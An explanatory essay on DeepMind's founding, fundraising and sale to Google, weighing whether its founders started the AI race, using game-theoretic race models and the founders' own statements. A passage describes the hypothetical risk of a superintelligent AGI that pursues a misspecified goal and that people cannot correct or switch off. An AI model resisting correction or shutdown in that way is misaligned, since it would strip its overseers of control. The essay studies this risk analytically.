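# DeepMind's founding and 2014 sale to Google: did they start the AI race, and are its founders to blame?

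## DeepMind from its founding to its sale, in outline

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence company that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010 and sold to Google in January 2014. From the start, it aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people can do. Now called Google DeepMind, it builds Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose AI models, and competes with OpenAI, Anthropic and others.

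Hassabis and Legg also thought that AGI might be a catastrophe. Critics have since asked whether the founders helped to bring on an AI race, in which each developer has reason to move faster, or take less care, because others might get there first. One reviewer of Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book about Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, assumes that they did, calling the three founders "the team that would inaugurate the AI race" in a Substack *Book Review*. Much of the inside story comes from Mallaby's book. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, reports that Mallaby talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours and also spoke to rivals, business partners and an estranged co-founder. Such access is rare, but it means that much of the story comes from Hassabis's own memory.

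### The founders and their aim

Hassabis, a former chess prodigy turned neuroscientist, was 34 when the company began. Legg, a New Zealander, had met Hassabis at a neuroscience research unit at University College London, and became DeepMind's chief scientist. Suleyman was the youngest, at 26. When Suleyman left DeepMind for a job at Google, Hassabis (2019) paid tribute to him in *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation*. Hassabis described him as a serial entrepreneur who helped get the company off the ground and later set up joint projects with Google on subjects such as the energy use of data centres.

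DeepMind's plan was very large for so small a company. Jonathan Levin, interviewing Hassabis for the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), summed it up as solving intelligence and then solving everything else. In August 2010, a month before the company legally existed, Hassabis gave a talk in San Francisco about ways of building AGI. The journalist Hal Hodson opens *DeepMind and Google*, his 2019 article for The Economist's magazine *1843*, with this talk. He writes that Hassabis stalled just before the word "AGI", as though only then hearing how ambitious it sounded.

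The hesitation fits Hassabis's account of the time. He wrote in 2019 that DeepMind had started out in "a very unfashionable area", and in *Announcing Google DeepMind* (2023) that many people in 2010 had thought general AI a far-fetched science fiction idea, decades away. Founders have a motive to remember things this way, but a LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's book offers some support. It reports that an early investor liked DeepMind in 2010 partly because backing it was so clearly contrarian. By late 2012 the same investor had decided that the company was too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer understands the complaint about expense but finds it bizarre that anyone thought DeepMind too mainstream in 2012. If the investor was even partly right, the founders were nearly alone in the field for only a short time.

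### What AGI is, and why some people feared it

AI programs in 2010 were narrow, each built for a single task such as playing chess or filtering spam. An AGI would be able to learn new kinds of work as a person does, and its abilities would not necessarily stop at the human level.

Designing AI is intellectual work, so a system that could do all such work could help to design its successor, which might then design a better one. The British mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion". By 2010 a small circle of philosophers, programmers and enthusiasts had added a second step. They argued that a very capable system would pursue whatever goal its makers gave it, and that makers could easily specify a goal that left out something people care about. If the system were also better than people at planning, it could be dangerous even without malice,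 because people might be unable to correct it or switch it off.

Hassabis and Legg took the danger seriously. TIME's 2023 article *The Control Key* recounts a conversation in which Hassabis told Elon Musk that machines could become superintelligent and perhaps decide to dispose of human beings. *Machine learning*, The Economist's report on the sale to Google, cited Legg's prediction that AI running amok would be the biggest existential risk to humans this century. They still pursued AGI, hoping that one careful group could build it safely.

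Most people in the field did not share the worry. In November 2015 *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, The New Yorker's profile of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, still found many prominent researchers who thought such fears implausible, or a distraction from nearer benefits and problems. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex". The sceptics could point to the AI systems of the day, which could barely guide a robot to open a door. So in 2010 the founders held two unusual beliefs: that AGI was near enough to be worth working on, and that it could go terribly wrong. People who thought AGI was centuries away had little reason to fear a company trying to build it.

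### The Atari result

In December 2013 DeepMind published the result it was best known for at the time of the sale. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) described a program that learned to play video games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. The program received the screen image, the score, a signal when a game ended and a list of possible moves. Its developers did not give it the rules or identify objects on the screen, such as the ball.

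The method joined two older ideas. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward: a program acts, its score changes, and it adjusts so as to score more. A deep neural network is a mathematical function of many layers with a great many adjustable numbers, and by 2013 such networks had become good at recognising images. In DeepMind's program the network took in the last four frames of the game, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and put out one number for each possible move. That number, written Q(s, a), is an estimate of the total reward to come after making move a in situation s. Training nudged each estimate towards a target:

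r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward the move just earned and s′ is the situation it led to. The last term is the network's own estimate for the best next move a′, and the factor γ, which is below one, makes later rewards count for less. The program thus corrected one guess using another, slightly better informed one, millions of times. Earlier attempts to do this with neural networks had tended to become unstable. Mnih and colleagues stored the million most recent frames and trained the network on random samples from them, because consecutive frames are too similar to teach it much.

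They used the same network design and learning method for all seven games and changed only one setting for one game, Space Invaders, because its lasers were invisible to the program at the usual timing. The program averaged 168 points at Breakout against 31 for an expert human player, 470 against 368 at Enduro, and 20 against minus 3 at Pong. It lost to the human at the other four games, fairly narrowly at Beam Rider but by 1,705 to 28,010 at Seaquest. Mnih and colleagues explained the heavy losses by saying that those games require a strategy that brings results only after a long time. The program did better than earlier ones at every game except Space Invaders, where a rival method with a hand-built object detector had reached a higher top score.

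The researchers trained a separate network for each game, so a network that had mastered Pong had learned nothing about Breakout. Only the learning procedure carried over from game to game. This mattered for AGI because a procedure that nobody had to rebuild by hand for each new task might in time learn a great many. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) treats the step from raw pixels to a playing strategy as a major achievement, but notes that the approach long failed on a few Atari games. In 2020, a version with an added controller to manage the learning succeeded on a set of 57 games.

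The result gave the founders a demonstration to show investors and buyers, to whom they had previously been able to offer only an argument. According to *The control key* (2023), Musk heard at the end of 2013 that Google was planning to buy DeepMind. The plan therefore already existed at about the time the paper appeared, so the result alone did not bring Google into negotiations.

### The order of events

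- The company came into being on 23 September 2010 as Friars 2022 Limited and took its present name that November, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*, an entry in the British company register.
- In the first winter it issued shares twice, on 22 December 2010 and 25 February 2011, as filings at Companies House show.
- Over the next winter it issued shares five times, between 28 December 2011 and 12 March 2012.
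- It issued shares four more times in 2013, between 28 March and 2 December, on the evidence of later filings at Companies House.
- In January 2014 Google bought the company, after agreeing to set up an ethics and safety review board.
- In August 2015 that ethics board met for the first time.
- In December 2015 Musk, Sam Altman and others launched OpenAI, a rival laboratory with the same goal.
- In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research team, to form Google DeepMind.
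- In August 2026 Hassabis gave up the post of chief executive and became chairman.

The share filings don't name the funding rounds. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian investor, wrote in a comment under the online post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that there were series A, B and C rounds, and that Tallinn's fund took part only in B and C, ending with about 1% of the company. Tallinn joined the board on 23 December 2011, five days before a share issue, so series B probably took place in the winter of 2011–12 and series A in the winter before.

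According to the list of directors at Companies House, Hassabis joined the board in December 2010 and was the only founder on it for the next year. An American venture capitalist and a British director joined in February 2011, and Legg, Suleyman and Tallinn all joined on the same day in December 2011. All three founders and the investors on the board left it on 24 January 2014. A London solicitor and two men with addresses at Google's offices in Dublin and California replaced them that day. Hassabis continued to run DeepMind day to day for another twelve years.

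Google was under pressure from rivals at the time of the 2023 merger. Alba and Love (2023), reporting for Bloomberg, called it the company's latest move to avoid falling behind in the AI race. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that it would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI", and Hassabis told staff that building general AI safely and responsibly required them to work faster. DeepMind was clearly in a race by then, but this was more than nine years after the sale and doesn't show that DeepMind started it.

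Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that the next flagship Gemini model was behind schedule and that senior researchers had left for OpenAI and Anthropic. Hassabis became chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who was second author on the Atari paper, took over daily operations without the title of chief executive and reports to Pichai. In messages to staff that Google published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis presented the move as a way to free Hassabis for larger questions. Hassabis wrote that AGI felt "close at hand" and that it was critical to get the next steps right. Pichai wrote that Google had to accelerate its work.

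### Three acts to judge separately

DeepMind's founders did at least three separate things: they founded the company, took investors' money, and sold to Google. People who blame them often speak as if these were a single act, but a person can condemn one and excuse another, because the acts differ in when they happened, who else took part, and what the founders could have known at the time.

When the founders started DeepMind in 2010, they had no results and few others were pursuing AGI. A critic who blames them just for founding it has to believe that even a small laboratory aiming at AGI was a mistake, perhaps because its existence would give others the idea. At that point, the founders could still have kept the group small, kept its work private or given up.

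The founders chose to raise money repeatedly over three years, and each time investors chose to provide it. The money paid for researchers, but it also gave outsiders a financial interest in the company's progress. Through the fundraising, several rich and well-connected people learned that a serious attempt at AGI had begun. Someone might accept a laboratory funded by modest grants and still object to one that owed its investors a return.

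In January 2014 the founders sold DeepMind to Google, giving legal control to one of the richest companies in the world. They knew more by then than at the founding, because their method had worked on at least some problems and large companies wanted it. Whether they chose badly depends on what else they could have done and how much the promised ethics board was worth. Neither question bears on their decision to start the company in 2010.

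One could fairly reply that the founding and the sale were connected. An AGI laboratory needs a great deal of money, and venture investors expect to get theirs back, often through a sale. The LessWrong *Book review* traces DeepMind's sale to funding constraints that had grown since 2010. If the founders could foresee this when they started the company, some of the blame for selling applies to that decision too, but only to the extent that they could foresee it. In 2010 the buyer, the date and the terms were all still undecided. Even if the 2014 sale was bad, that would not show that it had been wrong to start the company.

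## What counts as starting a race, and the case for blame

A race needs at least two developers, so DeepMind's founders started the AI race only if they caused developers who were working separately, or not working on AI at all, to compete. Being first in the field, speeding up a race already under way, or making it possible for someone else to start one doesn't count as starting a race.

### Starting a race and other ways of contributing to it

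A laboratory that set out to build AGI in 2010 would not have started a race if nobody had followed it. Its staff might have hurried because their money was running out, but they would have had no rival to beat. DeepMind would have been such a laboratory, the first in its field, if it had published its Atari paper and closed, and no one else had taken up the goal.

Now suppose that a second laboratory opens five years later because its founders want to reach AGI before the first one does. Both groups then have reason to hurry. The second founding starts the race because it turns a project into a contest, though the first gave the newcomers a rival. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces a May 2015 message in which Sam Altman, thinking like a second entrant, suggested to Musk that someone other than Google should build AI first.

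However, the second founding would not start a race if the two laboratories shared their results and neither minded which finished first. The first laboratory could itself start a race if other groups were already working separately towards AGI and its success gave them all reason to hurry. Fear of a rival can be enough to start a race, even if the rival is far behind. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) quotes Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

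Speeding up a race is also different from starting one. Google's 2023 merger of DeepMind with Google Brain may have sped up the AI race, but OpenAI was already a strong competitor by then.

The first laboratory can deserve blame even if it was only an enabler. A person can deserve blame for giving others a motive to do harm, particularly if the others' response was easy to predict. But the claim that DeepMind started the race needs stronger evidence than the claim that it helped to bring the race about.

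### A model of racing teams

Three months before Google bought DeepMind, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) set out a small mathematical model of this kind of contest in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first AGI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AGI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

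A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who succeeds safely, and if e is 1, it finds a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then succeed safely with a probability of about s − Δ, which is also what undercutting is worth to it. If it stands aside, the leader succeeds with probability s and the trailing team values that success at 1 − e, so standing aside is worth s(1 − e). The trailing team gains nothing by undercutting when

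s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have while still winning, so it chooses s = Δ/e, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result.

With a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses s = 0.6, and the risk of disaster is 40%. The leader can't be more careful without being undercut. At s = 0.8, for example, the trailing team would get 0.4 from standing aside and almost 0.5 from undercutting. If enmity rises to 1 and the gap stays the same, the leader's safety falls to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70%. If enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

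A team with no competitors would gain nothing by cutting its precautions and would lower its own chance of success, so it chooses full safety (s = 1) and the risk is zero. This result assumes that anyone willing to go slowly enough can achieve total safety, which may be untrue of AGI.

Extra teams usually make things worse. Suppose enmity is 1, each team's capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and every team knows the others' capabilities. The average risk is then 67% with two teams and 83% with five, because the top two are likely to be closer together. This doesn't hold when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because only weak teams then cut corners and the winner among many teams is seldom weak.

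*Racing to the Precipice* also reports a surprising result in its abstract, which its model only partly supports: danger rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. In the model, it is always safest if no team knows any capability, even its own, but public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and capability matters little. With two teams, enmity of 0.2 and capabilities between 0 and 0.2, the formulas give a risk of 50% if nobody knows any capability, 67% if everybody knows both, and 89% if each team knows only its own. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge the exception in the body of the paper.

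### What the model leaves out

In an online summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager criticise the model's assumptions that the team with the best score is certain to win and that only the winner's precautions matter. They replace the first assumption with a contest in which the leading team is more likely, but not certain, to win. A number called decisiveness sets how much a lead improves a team's chance of winning. A team with a lead of 0.3 in score wins 57% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 95% of the time when it is 10.

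This changes the results substantially. When luck matters enough, cutting corners gives too small an advantage to justify the added risk of an accident, and the race is completely safe. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races, where luck matters little. But when Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's conduct affect safety too, expected risk rises, because each team bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness.

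In the 2013 model, teams also choose only once, so they can't slow down, watch what a rival does and respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety research, both firms risk losing all future profits. If that risk is low, the only stable outcome of the kind they study is for both firms to race. In a middle range, they may either race or hold back together, depending on what each expects of the other. If the risk is high enough, the stable outcome is for both to hold back. Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. This is nearly the opposite of the 2013 finding about information.

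So developers might hold back if a technology is very dangerous. But the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model count only their own lost profits, which may be tiny compared with everyone else's losses. Both firms also know how large the risk is, while real developers disagree about it. A firm whose managers regard talk of catastrophe as a "Frankenstein complex" will race at a level of danger that would stop a more worried firm.

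The model fixes the number of teams and their enmity from the start. This is its most important limitation for judging DeepMind, because the question about the founders is whether their choices changed either one.

### How a sale could lower the risk or raise it

Suppose Google and DeepMind had been the only two teams in 2013, with a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5. As separate teams, they would have run a 40% risk of disaster, and a sale that merged them would have removed that risk. Armstrong and colleagues thought encouraging groups to merge was the most helpful way to reduce the number of competitors. By this reasoning, the founders could have sold the company for the sake of safety.

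Now suppose the sale alarms someone who had been content to stay out but distrusts the buyer, and who founds a new laboratory 0.3 behind, with enmity of 1. The risk rises from 40% before the sale to 70%. If the merger had doubled the lead to 0.6, the risk would be back at 40%, since only the ratio of lead to enmity matters. Selling to a powerful buyer can therefore reduce the risk if it increases the lead by a larger factor than it increases enmity.

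Even that may be too hopeful, because Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in a related model a larger gap lowers risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that a moderately hostile competitor that has fallen behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. A highly hostile one has less to lose by taking the risk. A large lead for Google might therefore have frightened some competitors into recklessness.

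Some of OpenAI's founders felt hostile towards DeepMind. In a 2016 email reproduced in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, Musk wrote that "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress" and complained of the company's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Greg Brockman, another OpenAI co-founder, sounded less extreme in a January 2018 email that OpenAI (2024) published, where he argued for more work on safety because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". That implies an enmity below 1, since a person with an enmity of 1 would consider losing the race as bad as the disaster.

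Google's money might also have made DeepMind safer while it had almost no rivals, and less safe once it had many. This inference rests on a model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of disaster depends on the number of firms. When there are few, they can put more into safety, and the risk can fall.

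The sale also changed DeepMind's owner without dissolving the team. Google Brain and DeepMind remained separate for nine years, so the purchase was at best an incomplete version of the merger in the model. Two teams under one owner can still compete for resources. In July 2017, Brockman's colleague Ilya Sutskever noted that Google Brain's heavy use of computers reduced what DeepMind could use.

### The case for blame in five premises

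A critic can put the case against the founders as an argument with five premises:

1. The founders' acts helped to cause an AI race.
2. That race makes a catastrophe likelier.
3. The founders could have foreseen this when they acted.
4. They had a better option.
5. Nothing they did or intended justifies or excuses their choice.

If all five premises are true, the founders deserve some blame. The first requires only that they helped to cause a race, so the argument can succeed even if OpenAI's founding started the race. A critic also has to make the case separately for DeepMind's founding, its funding and its sale.

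The reply that someone else would have done the same thing anyway is an objection to the fourth premise, since an alternative that leaves the world no safer is hardly a better option. The fifth premise covers two kinds of defence, justification and excuse. Someone justifying the sale, for example, would have to show that it was right, all things considered, while someone excusing it would concede that it was wrong but argue that the founders were not fully responsible, perhaps because Google had misled them.

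Blame also comes in degrees. It grows with the size of the risk and with how much the founders added to it, and it is greater if they predicted the harm themselves than if they could barely have foreseen it. The second premise is about the world, not the founders' conduct, so one can test it before looking at what they did.

### Does racing make a catastrophe likelier?

The simplest reason to think so is that racing leaves less time for safety work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes development as safe as long as an actor's capabilities stay below the level the actor can handle safely. If racing doubles the pace, each generation of AI lasts half as long before a stronger one replaces it, so researchers have half as long to use it for safety work. They then reach each level of capability knowing less about how to control it.

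How much this matters depends on how quickly safety research progresses. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the effect for three laboratories competing during a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they raced, they would finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power each may use for research, chosen to serve their joint interest, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4%.

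The contrast is less impressive than it looks. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose a strength of competition that would make the laboratories race that fast. Gan calls the figures illustrative, and they also depend on the assumption that a year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. If researchers learned little from the extra months, delay would mostly mean living longer with dangerous systems. Someone who doubts that safety research can make progress before AGI is close therefore has good reason to doubt the second premise too, at least as applied to 2010.

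A second mechanism does not depend on time. A firm that spends on safety what its rivals spend on speed is more likely to lose. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, each additional firm leads the others to shift resources from safety to speed. Once there are enough firms, they all keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, that a firm that drops out will suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. This fits the behaviour of company leaders who warn about AGI while spending billions building it.

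Behavioural evidence also supports this, though it is more limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), volunteers in a racing game responded to their opponent's previous choices, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Attitudes to risk alone did not explain their choices. However, the stakes in a laboratory game are very different from the risk of losing control of an AI system.

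The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence on how well these work in the long run. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that AI executives and researchers increasingly see a race they cannot safely slow on their own. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called racing ahead at all costs "absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". These people know the business well, but they may also welcome rules that bind their rivals, so their testimony is better evidence that the pressure exists than of how much harm it does.

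*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing also encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder, and that it may let the least cautious developer decide the outcome for everyone.

But competition does not always lead to haste. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that a firm may rush to deploy AI if going first brings a large advantage, but may also hold back to let a rival experiment first and learn from the results. The second premise is therefore most plausible for a close race with a very large prize for finishing first. It has little bearing on ordinary rivalry between research groups, and the size of the added danger remains unknown.

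### A race or a monopoly

Defenders of competition reply that having only one group build AGI might be worse. That group might gain power over everyone else, and even a safe AGI would be catastrophic if a tyrant controlled it. Several of OpenAI's founders held this view. In a September 2017 letter that OpenAI later published, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI's aim was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship" and that they shared his concern that Hassabis could create one.

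The race model gives a rough estimate of how bad a monopoly would have to be for a race to be better. If a safe outcome with power widely spread is worth 1, and a race that avoids disaster always ends that way, then a race with a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5 is worth 0.6. In the model, a lone team always avoids disaster, so its monopoly would have to destroy more than 40% of the value of the future before the race became the better bet. At an enmity of 1, the threshold is 70%. If the lone team itself ran a 10% risk of disaster, the 40% threshold would fall to about a third.

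A lone team might well be less safe than the model assumes. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares one project with several and points out that competitors have an incentive to scrutinise one another's systems, publish work on safety and win over customers who want safe products. With a single project, fewer outsiders would have the skill to expose wrongdoing, and other people would probably get less access to advanced AI. The paper concludes, very tentatively, that merging the projects would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. But the merged project it considers is very large and closely tied to the American government. DeepMind in 2010 was a small London company with no comparable power, and its founders hoped for one careful group working without competitors.

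A race may not prevent a monopoly anyway. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if AI begins to improve itself very quickly, the first project to build AGI could decide what happens next for the whole world. The race would then only determine who gets the monopoly, after encouraging every contestant to take risks. Brockman and Sutskever's letter shows how easily this could happen. They objected to terms under which Musk, who had helped found OpenAI because he feared Hassabis would become a dictator, could have ended up with absolute control of AGI.

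If progress is slower, rivals can catch up, and competition would help keep power spread out. But then a single early project would not hold a monopoly for long, and the prize for reaching AGI first would be smaller, which gives everyone less reason to cut corners. A monopoly is therefore most frightening under largely the same conditions that make racing for it most dangerous.

This leaves the defenders with a narrower argument, that a second entrant is worth the added risk if it would use AGI much better than the first. Whether it would depends on who the two contestants are, and each is likely to overrate itself. The second premise holds up fairly well if "catastrophe" means losing control of AGI in a close race. A critic who also counts dictatorship as a catastrophe has a harder case to make, because they would need to show that DeepMind, left alone, could have been trusted with AGI.

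## Why people who feared AGI founded a company to build it

DeepMind's founders thought they would build AGI more safely than most because they took its dangers seriously. But the three differed in how much they worried and what they worried about.

### What each founder believed

Legg's concern is the oldest on record. In the conference talk *System Two Safety*, Legg (2023) said he had been thinking about AGI safety for about 20 years. That goes back to roughly 2003, when he gave up software engineering to study for a doctorate.

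His thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (2008), is a mathematical study of AIXI, an ideal agent devised by his supervisor, Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build it, because it would need infinite computing power. But AIXI is extremely intelligent by definition, and it has no human qualities and pursues whatever its reward measures. Legg also considered what such machines would mean for the world, and in an early online exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, he remarked that very little could stop a superintelligent machine on a mission.

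Hassabis and Legg bonded over a lecture on superintelligence that Legg gave in 2009, possibly his public lecture at Birkbeck College, London, on 31 October. Legg's outline for the Birkbeck lecture, published in *Machine super intelligence* (Wood, 2009), ended with the question of whether building a superintelligent machine was a good idea.

The last of Legg's 43 slides described a scenario for the early 2020s, which Wood (2009) reported in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*. Legg assumed that by then powerful desktop computers would be common, researchers would understand deep neural networks well, and neuroscientists would largely understand how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would be working on brain-like AGI, and the most promising groups would get time on supercomputers about a thousand times faster than the desktop machines. A nearly human-level program might suddenly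 become superintelligent when nobody had a practical theory of how to make it safe.

Al Fin's *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009) reports that Legg expected human-level AI between 2025 and 2028, and was 90% confident that it would come between 2018 and 2036. His forecast has hardly changed since. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he gives a 50% chance of a minimal form of AGI by 2028.

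In 2011, Legg answered a LessWrong member's emailed questions about the risk from AI. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered disease. Asked how likely human extinction was if people built AI badly, he put the chance of its happening within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said that nobody had a good estimate. He also said that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might secretly panic and start "some kind of arms race". This prediction is the best evidence that any founder foresaw the harm that critics now blame on them. He made it after DeepMind's founding, but before most of the fundraising and well before the sale. However, he expected the panic to come from fear of AI in general, and did not mention that DeepMind's own success might set it off.

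Hassabis's early views are harder to date, since he warned Musk about machines disposing of human beings only after DeepMind had started. Mallaby's book places him outside the circle of futurists that Legg belonged to. Hassabis wanted AGI chiefly for scientific discovery and hoped to understand nature better than Newton or Einstein had. Software Engineering Daily's *Demis Hassabis and the Race to Build AI with Sebastian Mallaby* (2026) describes him as believing that AGI was achievable and that people should build it safely and deliberately. While Legg could see danger in the idea of a powerful agent pursuing a goal, Hassabis seems to have worried more about people building one in a hurry.

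Suleyman paid more attention to what AI would do to society, including the chance that it would destroy jobs and the tax revenue that depends on them. He was also the keenest of the three to press Google for an ethics board. Concerns like these arise even if an AGI always does what its makers want. Most of the evidence that he held them comes from 2013 or later, so it is a poor guide to what he thought when he co-founded DeepMind at 25 or 26.

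In judging blame, a founder counts as safety-aware if he already believed when starting the company that AGI might cause a catastrophe. Legg clearly did, Hassabis very probably did, and it is unclear whether Suleyman did.

### The single-project plan

According to Mallaby, Hassabis imagined gathering elite scientists at a secluded research centre to work only on safe superintelligence. They would reach it well before anyone else, and as they got close they would use their lead to slow down and check each step. Some writers call this the "singleton" scenario.

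People usually compared the effort to build AGI with the Manhattan Project, the secret American atomic bomb programme. Hassabis described DeepMind to Musk as a Manhattan Project and himself as a modern Oppenheimer, according to *DeepMind往事* (2026), an essay which draws on his biography and was published by the Chinese business news site Huxiu. Ben Goertzel, who ran his own thinly funded AGI project, asked in a blog post, *What would it take to move rapidly* (2010), whether fast progress would take a full "AGI Manhattan Project" or something smaller.

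The Manhattan Project is an awkward model for a plan to avoid a race. The American government started it for fear of a German bomb, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the first American test. The government also had wartime powers to keep scientists at a guarded site and buy up scarce uranium. DeepMind, a London start-up, couldn't stop its staff from leaving or its visitors from starting labs elsewhere.

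The plan also depended on a long lead. A group two years ahead of its nearest rival can spend at most two years on extra checks before the rival catches up. It must also notice that it is close to AGI in time to slow down, which is hard if nobody agrees on what AGI will look like.

Legg had argued against a single project a year before. *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI* quotes his August 2009 blog post about the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. As Legg understood it, the institute thought AGI was too dangerous for anything except one centrally coordinated effort. He replied that "betting on one horse" meant almost certain failure. He preferred a parent organisation that would back several promising teams, much as a venture capital firm does, and drop those that made no progress. General ideas about safety would develop in the background. Once a team began to make serious progress,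 the focus would shift to making its design as safe as possible.

Legg and Hassabis therefore agreed that most of the safety work should happen late. Legg's reason, given in 2011, was that researchers can't make something safe until they know how it will work. This is a fair point about detailed engineering, but waiting leaves the most important work for the period when a rival would be most dangerous. Researchers can also study a design's safety without rushing to complete it.

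### Why a company

Hassabis and Legg could have stayed at University College London, but they were too junior to build a large team there. Hassabis had finished his doctorate in 2009, and Legg was a postdoctoral researcher with a grant from the Swiss National Science Foundation. Researchers at that stage normally work in someone else's laboratory and can't hire dozens of people. Hassabis and Legg would first have had to win professorships and then a long series of grants, in a field that most reviewers thought eccentric. Legg expected human-level AI in about 16 years, so a decade spent becoming eligible to start would have used up much of that time.

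A company could also have everyone work toward one goal. University scientists build their reputations on separate papers, and their students leave after a few years. A company can pay programmers and scientists to work on a shared system, and it can keep the results private. Hassabis already knew how to run a company because he had founded a video game studio, and in 2009 Legg had sketched an organisation modelled on an investment firm.

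Choosing a company made it harder for people who feared AGI to act cautiously. A university laboratory can spend five years finding out that an idea is unsafe, and its funders lose little. Investors in a company expect growth, and the founders may have to show them progress just when it would be safer to pause. Starting in a university would have suited the founders' fears better, but it would have been too slow for Legg's timetable.

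### "Better us than someone careless"

The founders' reasoning, put together from their plans and statements, comes to this:

1. AGI is coming anyway.
2. Whoever builds it first will shape it.
3. Careful builders are better than careless ones.
4. So careful people should try to build it first.

Similar reasoning was common among people who worried about AGI. An online discussion, *Heading off a nearterm AGI arms race*, included "Help good guys beat the race" among its suggested responses.

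Legg had some grounds in 2009 for thinking that AGI was coming anyway. Computers were getting steadily faster, and Wood pointed out that research was going on independently in many parts of the world. The argument depends on the historical claim that AGI would have come at about the same time without DeepMind, because a 30-year delay would have left much more time for safety research. The belief that AGI was coming anyway is also hard to reconcile with the single-project plan. If many groups were bound to pursue AGI, as Legg predicted on his last slide, a single group was unlikely to remain without competitors long enough to slow down at the end.

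Whether the first builder shapes AGI depends on how quickly AI can improve itself, and Legg was unsure about this. He said in 2011 that people who understood a human-level system would probably be the ones to scale it up, and that the system might then improve itself very quickly or might be unable to. If progress is gradual, the first builder can do little more than set an example. Even a builder with a decisive lead shapes AGI only while it controls its own laboratory, and founders who take investors' money may not keep that control.

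Other things being equal, careful builders are better than careless ones, and awareness of the problem was scarce. Tallinn told Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell that the AI developers he had talked to "aren't necessarily aware of these issues" (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). But a developer can be aware of a danger and still run the risk, and a conscientious leader with a narrow lead may feel forced to take the same chances as anyone else. DeepMind's caution would be worth little if it gave way under competition, and in 2010 nobody had tested whether it would.

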